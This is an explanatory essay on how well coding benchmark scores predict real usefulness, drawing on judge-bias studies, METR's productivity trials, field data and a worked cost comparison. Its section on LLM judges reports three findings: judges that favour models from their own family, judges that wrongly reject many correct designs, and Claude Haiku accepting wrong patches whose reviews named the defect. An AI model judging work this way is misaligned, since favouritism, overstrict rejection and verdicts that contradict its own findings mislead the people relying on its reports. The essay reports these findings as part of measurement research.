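LLM judges do much worse at predicting which code a developer will prefer. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges pairs of answers from which users had chosen one. The best judges matched the user's choice 68% of the time for autocomplete, 67% for chat and 56% for requested edits, compared with 50% for guessing. In a sample of 30 examples, the majority vote of human annotators matched the user's choice 83%, 70% and 67% of the time, respectively.

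The judges' figures count only decisions that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68% on autocomplete by that measure but 56% over all the pairs, which implies that its choice changed with the order, or it gave no valid answer, on about 18% of them. Grading one patch at a time, as FrontierCode does, avoids this problem but doesn't remove differences in taste. For autocomplete, judges gave too little weight to clarity, and in chat they preferred longer explanations while users preferred shorter ones.

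Judges can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Blocking criteria magnify such errors. If a rubric has ten blocking criteria that depend on the judge, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a perfect patch on each, about 40% of perfect patches will score zero.

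*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku, at a high reasoning setting, accepted 28 wrong patches even though 16 of those reviews named the defect. A harness that records only the verdict would not show that the model had found the bug in those 16 cases.

In tests outside coding, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models used as judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family. A detailed rubric may not prevent this, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence of the same preference in rubric-based grading. A benchmark's owner can test for this bias by regrading a sample of patches with a judge from another developer and comparing both sets of verdicts with human ones.

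### One project's taste

In METR's study, the adjusted gap between the share of code that passed the tests and the share maintainers would merge was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest maintainer may have been stricter, or the project may have standards that are harder for agents to meet. Pytest had only one reviewer, so there is no way to tell from the study which explanation is right. Either way, the average across these three projects is a poor predictor of the gap in another project.

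FrontierCode covers many more projects, so its average depends less on any one of them. But a team that cares about its own codebase needs criteria from that codebase. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that criteria written from the problem description alone can miss a project's interfaces and conventions, so it has an agent explore the repository before writing them. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* takes a similar approach for teams that can't easily run old versions of their software. *MathlibPR* (2026) uses the history of a single project, Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. It shows a model one version of a change and asks whether the maintainers accepted that version. Every version already builds, and the benchmark hides the reviewers' comments.

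Past merge decisions are an imperfect ground truth for judging code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes involving coding agents and found that some stayed unmerged for reasons of workflow or timing that had little to do with the code. Maintainers also merge changes that don't work as described. Of the 30 merged performance fixes by agents in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. For 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the unfixed code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) concludes from 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents that merging is not a reliable sign of code quality.

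A team can reduce these problems by running a small version of METR's study on its own code. It would mix agents' patches with human ones, hide who wrote them, and have two maintainers review each patch separately. It should also let the agent revise once after comments, because the team would use the agent that way, and record the result before and after.

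## Whether a higher score means a more useful tool

A patch that maintainers would merge can still take more time than it saves if a developer has to spend an hour correcting it first. Suppose a model fixes Django's username bug in two minutes, the developer takes 15 minutes to check the patch, and writing the two-line change by hand would have taken ten. A benchmark counts this as a success, but the developer has lost seven minutes.

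Usefulness can mean several things, and a benchmark score can miss each of them for a different reason.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Why a score can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Hours from starting a task to merging it | The harness ignores the time people spend writing requests, waiting, reading and correcting |
| Suggestions kept | Share of suggestions that users accept and leave in the code | A correct suggestion can arrive too late or interrupt someone who already knew what to type |
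| Work accepted | Share of finished projects that a client would take | Tests check particular behaviour, while a client judges everything delivered |
| Later defects | Bugs, reversed changes and outages in the following months | Grading ends when the tests finish |

### Autocomplete and chat in a timed test

In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues timed 243 people, mostly computer science students, as they solved programming tasks in a web editor. Each participant had 35 minutes and worked either unaided or with autocomplete or chat from one of seven models. Those models are now obsolete, but the study is still useful because it compared several models whose benchmark scores were known. The 17 tasks included HumanEval problems, data manipulation and changes to existing code. The models could not see the task description unless the participant typed it in, because a tool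 at work has no direct access to a developer's intentions either.

People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The average was 78 seconds shorter with GPT-3.5, 64 shorter with CodeLlama-34b and 60 shorter with GPT-4o, but 10 seconds longer with CodeLlama-7b. Only the reduction with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people finished.

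The model with the lowest benchmark scores also helped users least, which is evidence that the benchmarks reflect usefulness. But the size of a benchmark gap was a poor guide to the time saved. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, yet its users were only 8.3% faster, and the margin of error included no difference. One likely reason is that a model can only shorten part of the job. If users spend half of a 400-second task understanding it and checking the result, even an instant and perfect model can save no more than 200 seconds.

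The benefit also seemed to depend on the task. Models cut the time spent on data manipulation by about 26% but increased the time spent on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval, by about 11%.

Acceptance rates gave yet another ranking. Participants accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's autocomplete suggestions, 9% of CodeLlama-7b's and 5% of CodeLlama-34b's, although CodeLlama-34b saved time and CodeLlama-7b didn't. The gap between the two CodeLlama models could be chance. But once accepted, CodeLlama-34b's suggestions stayed in the code more often over the next minute than CodeLlama-7b's, a difference that a tool recording only acceptances would miss.

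*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites an earlier finding that acceptance of suggestions predicts perceived productivity better than other usage measures do. This is compatible with the results of Mozannar and colleagues, who found that acceptance was associated with how helpful people thought the model was, but not with how fast they worked.

Newer acceptance figures are scarce, as most research has moved on to agents. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) still relies on an older report that users of the widely used coding assistant GitHub Copilot accept about 30% of suggestions. The average in the timed test was 11.3%. Participants were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for, so a tool can raise its acceptance rate simply by interrupting less. Copilot's higher rate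 therefore doesn't mean it is nearly three times as good.

### Votes from people's own editors

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences from developers working on their own code. Its VS Code extension showed two completions from different models, and the user accepted one or kept typing. Both completions appeared at the same time so that a faster model had no advantage. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions served.

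The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with those from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. Its correlation with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat answers, was 0.62.

Ten models are too few to show that benchmarks are useless here. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.10 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Five of the ten were also nearly tied, so their order is partly arbitrary.

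Still, a plausible reason for a mismatch is that most requests in Copilot Arena involved infilling, which LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench don't test. Chat models were close to unusable for this at first, mainly because they repeated existing code or got the format wrong. Chi and colleagues told the models to repeat a little of the surrounding code and had software trim the overlap. On an infilling benchmark, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. Users of an editor would notice that improvement immediately, but general coding benchmarks would not have predicted it.

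Users were also less likely to accept either completion when the two took longer to appear, so a slow model could have fewer completions accepted in a real editor even if people preferred its code.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether AI tools save time on real work. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

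Each developer listed real issues and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each issue. Defining the tasks in advance matters because AI can otherwise inflate the number of tasks completed, for instance by making it easy to split one change into three. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and the recorded time included any changes reviewers asked for.

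The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning 38%.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on issues they knew well.

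Benchmarks don't include this comparison with an expert. A model might solve half of a project's issues and still slow down someone who knows the code thoroughly. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, since people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code could well be faster with AI. The tools in the study are also long out of date. The gap between how fast developers believed they were and how fast they actually were may be the more lasting finding, because many teams choose tools by asking people how much time they save.

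### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval |
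|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers them very weak evidence, mainly because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

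Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on four tasks out of five and 80% on the fifth, and all five take equally long by hand. The overall saving is 24%, but an experiment will measure only 10% if developers keep the fifth kind of task out of it.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, and couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025.

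Studies without a no-AI condition tend to report much higher figures. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants estimated a median speedup of 3 times and an increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The implied time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI, which made a similar estimate for the engineers behind OpenAI's Codex, explains that such numbers are upper bounds because people without AI would have built less, or built something simpler.

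### More code without more finished work

Other studies have found clear gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI assistants increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They predicted how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the output of colleagues who never used either one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April.

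The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so the most ambitious may have started first. The researchers checked for this by pretending the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found no effect, as they should have. That makes the result more believable, though it can't rule out something else that happened to adopters in January. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. They acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

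*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from about 700 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, almost exactly the Microsoft figure, and lines of code by 30%. The study also measured the number of issues resolved, which counts work only after it reaches users. That number did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the issues had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

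They trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If reviewers can handle 50 changes a week and developers begin to submit 60, the team still merges 50. A model that writes more working code won't help such a team much, but one that writes shorter, clearer patches might.

Some signs also point to later defects. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from Faros AI, an analytics company, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the individual gains in output had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. These data can't prove that AI caused the extra bugs, but they describe problems that a benchmark can't record if it grades code on the day it is written.

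### Whole projects and private code

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) directly tests whether a client would accept an agent's work. The agent receives real freelance projects that human professionals were paid to complete, and its score is the share of projects where evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The projects come from many fields besides software.

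The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model at its high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even at 41.3%, a client who handed over ten projects would get about six back below professional standard, and would have to work out which ones they were.

The same results include two models that were close on two tests of practical work but far apart on a third. Fable 5.2 did twice as well on freelance projects as one of the two models at 21%, but led it by only about 2 points on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer (89.3% against 87.2%). On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, that model's Elo rating was slightly higher than Fable 5.2's, at 1800 against 1785.

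Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks drawn from private code that the company licensed from working businesses. In one, the agent must repair an invoicing service so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The repair involves two outside services and company-specific rules. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs in all. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI came last with 16.2%.

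Ten tasks are a very small sample, even with eight attempts at each. Fable 5.1's margin of error is between 11 and 30 points, depending on how consistently it solved or failed the same task. GLM-5.3 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on these tasks, although both scored about 96% or more on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. A single task that GLM-5.3 always solved and Kimi K3 never did would produce that 10-point gap.

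Older results also suggest that close rankings on public code are unreliable. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%. The order reversed on tasks from private commercial code, where GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. The gap on private code is also small and may be partly due to chance, which is a further reason not to choose between two such models on the public score.

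### How large a lead has to be

Benchmarks still have some value. In the timed test, the model with the lowest benchmark scores was the only one that saved no time. Success on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% while coding benchmark scores also rose steeply.

METR also compared an older and a newer model directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with only one task, but it suggests the same conclusion.

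Large differences in score reflect differences in usefulness because a much stronger model tends to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, when base models differed greatly in ability, tests of them predicted how they would later rank as agents. A small difference in score can easily matter less than things the benchmark doesn't measure, such as speed, the readability of patches or how well the model works with a particular editor.

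Suppose, for illustration, that a model's usefulness equals its benchmark score plus or minus an error specific to that model, and that these errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with a 3-point lead would then be more useful about 66% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. With a 20-point lead, the figure would be more than 99%. A team can therefore use public scores to cut a list of fifteen models to three, but it shouldn't use them to choose among those three.

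A high rank also doesn't mean a model is good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### A trial on a team's own tasks

Suppose a team of six developers is choosing between two models, A and B, for its coding agent. The team draws 30 tasks at random from the changes it merged in the past three months, so that nobody can pick tasks that favour one model. For each task, it restores the repository to its state before the change, removes the later history and gives the agent the original ticket. Each model runs in the scaffold the team would use in practice and produces one patch per task.

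That makes 60 patches. Someone removes anything that identifies the model and randomly assigns each developer ten patches, five from each model. Nobody gets a task they originally solved, and nobody sees both patches for the same task, because reading the first would make the second quicker to judge. Developers time how long they take to read each patch and correct it until it is fit to merge. If a patch is hopeless, the developer writes the change by hand, and that time counts too.

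The results might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Patches fit to merge as they are | 9 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Reading time per task | 15 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Correcting or rewriting time per task | 30 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Developer's time at $90 an hour | $67.50 | $54.00 |
| Model's bill per task | $3.00 | $5.00 |
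| Total cost per task | $70.50 | $59.00 |

Model A passes more tests and costs less to run, but Model B is cheaper overall because its patches need less repair. A team has to measure running costs in its own runs, because the price of a task depends on the prompt, the effort setting, the scaffold and how much text the provider can reuse from earlier requests. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two published comparisons that disagreed about cost for these reasons.

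The team should also estimate the uncertainty in this result. Suppose the difference in time between the two patches for a task has a standard deviation of 25 minutes. With 30 tasks, the margin of error on B's 9-minute advantage is also about 9 minutes, so the true advantage could be anywhere from zero to about 18 minutes a task. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the margin to about 6.5 minutes. The team might reasonably choose B anyway, since switching later is easy, but it shouldn't claim to have proved B better.

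The trial takes about 40 hours of developers' time and costs roughly $3,900, including the charges for using the models. At a saving of $11.50 per task, it would pay for itself after about 340 tasks, assuming the team would otherwise have chosen A. A very small team may do better to try ten tasks and look only for a large difference.

This design compares two models with each other. To find out whether either is better than no AI, the team would need a third group of tasks that developers do without AI, and would assign each task to a group at random after the developer has described it, as in METR's trial. For an autocomplete tool, the team could switch models at random from day to day, without telling anyone which is running, and measure how much accepted code is still there a week later.

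Testing a model on old tasks can't reveal defects that would appear later, because nobody deploys the patches it writes. After choosing a model, the team can label the agent's changes and, after three months, compare them with similar changes written by hand, counting bug reports, reverts and hours spent on repairs.
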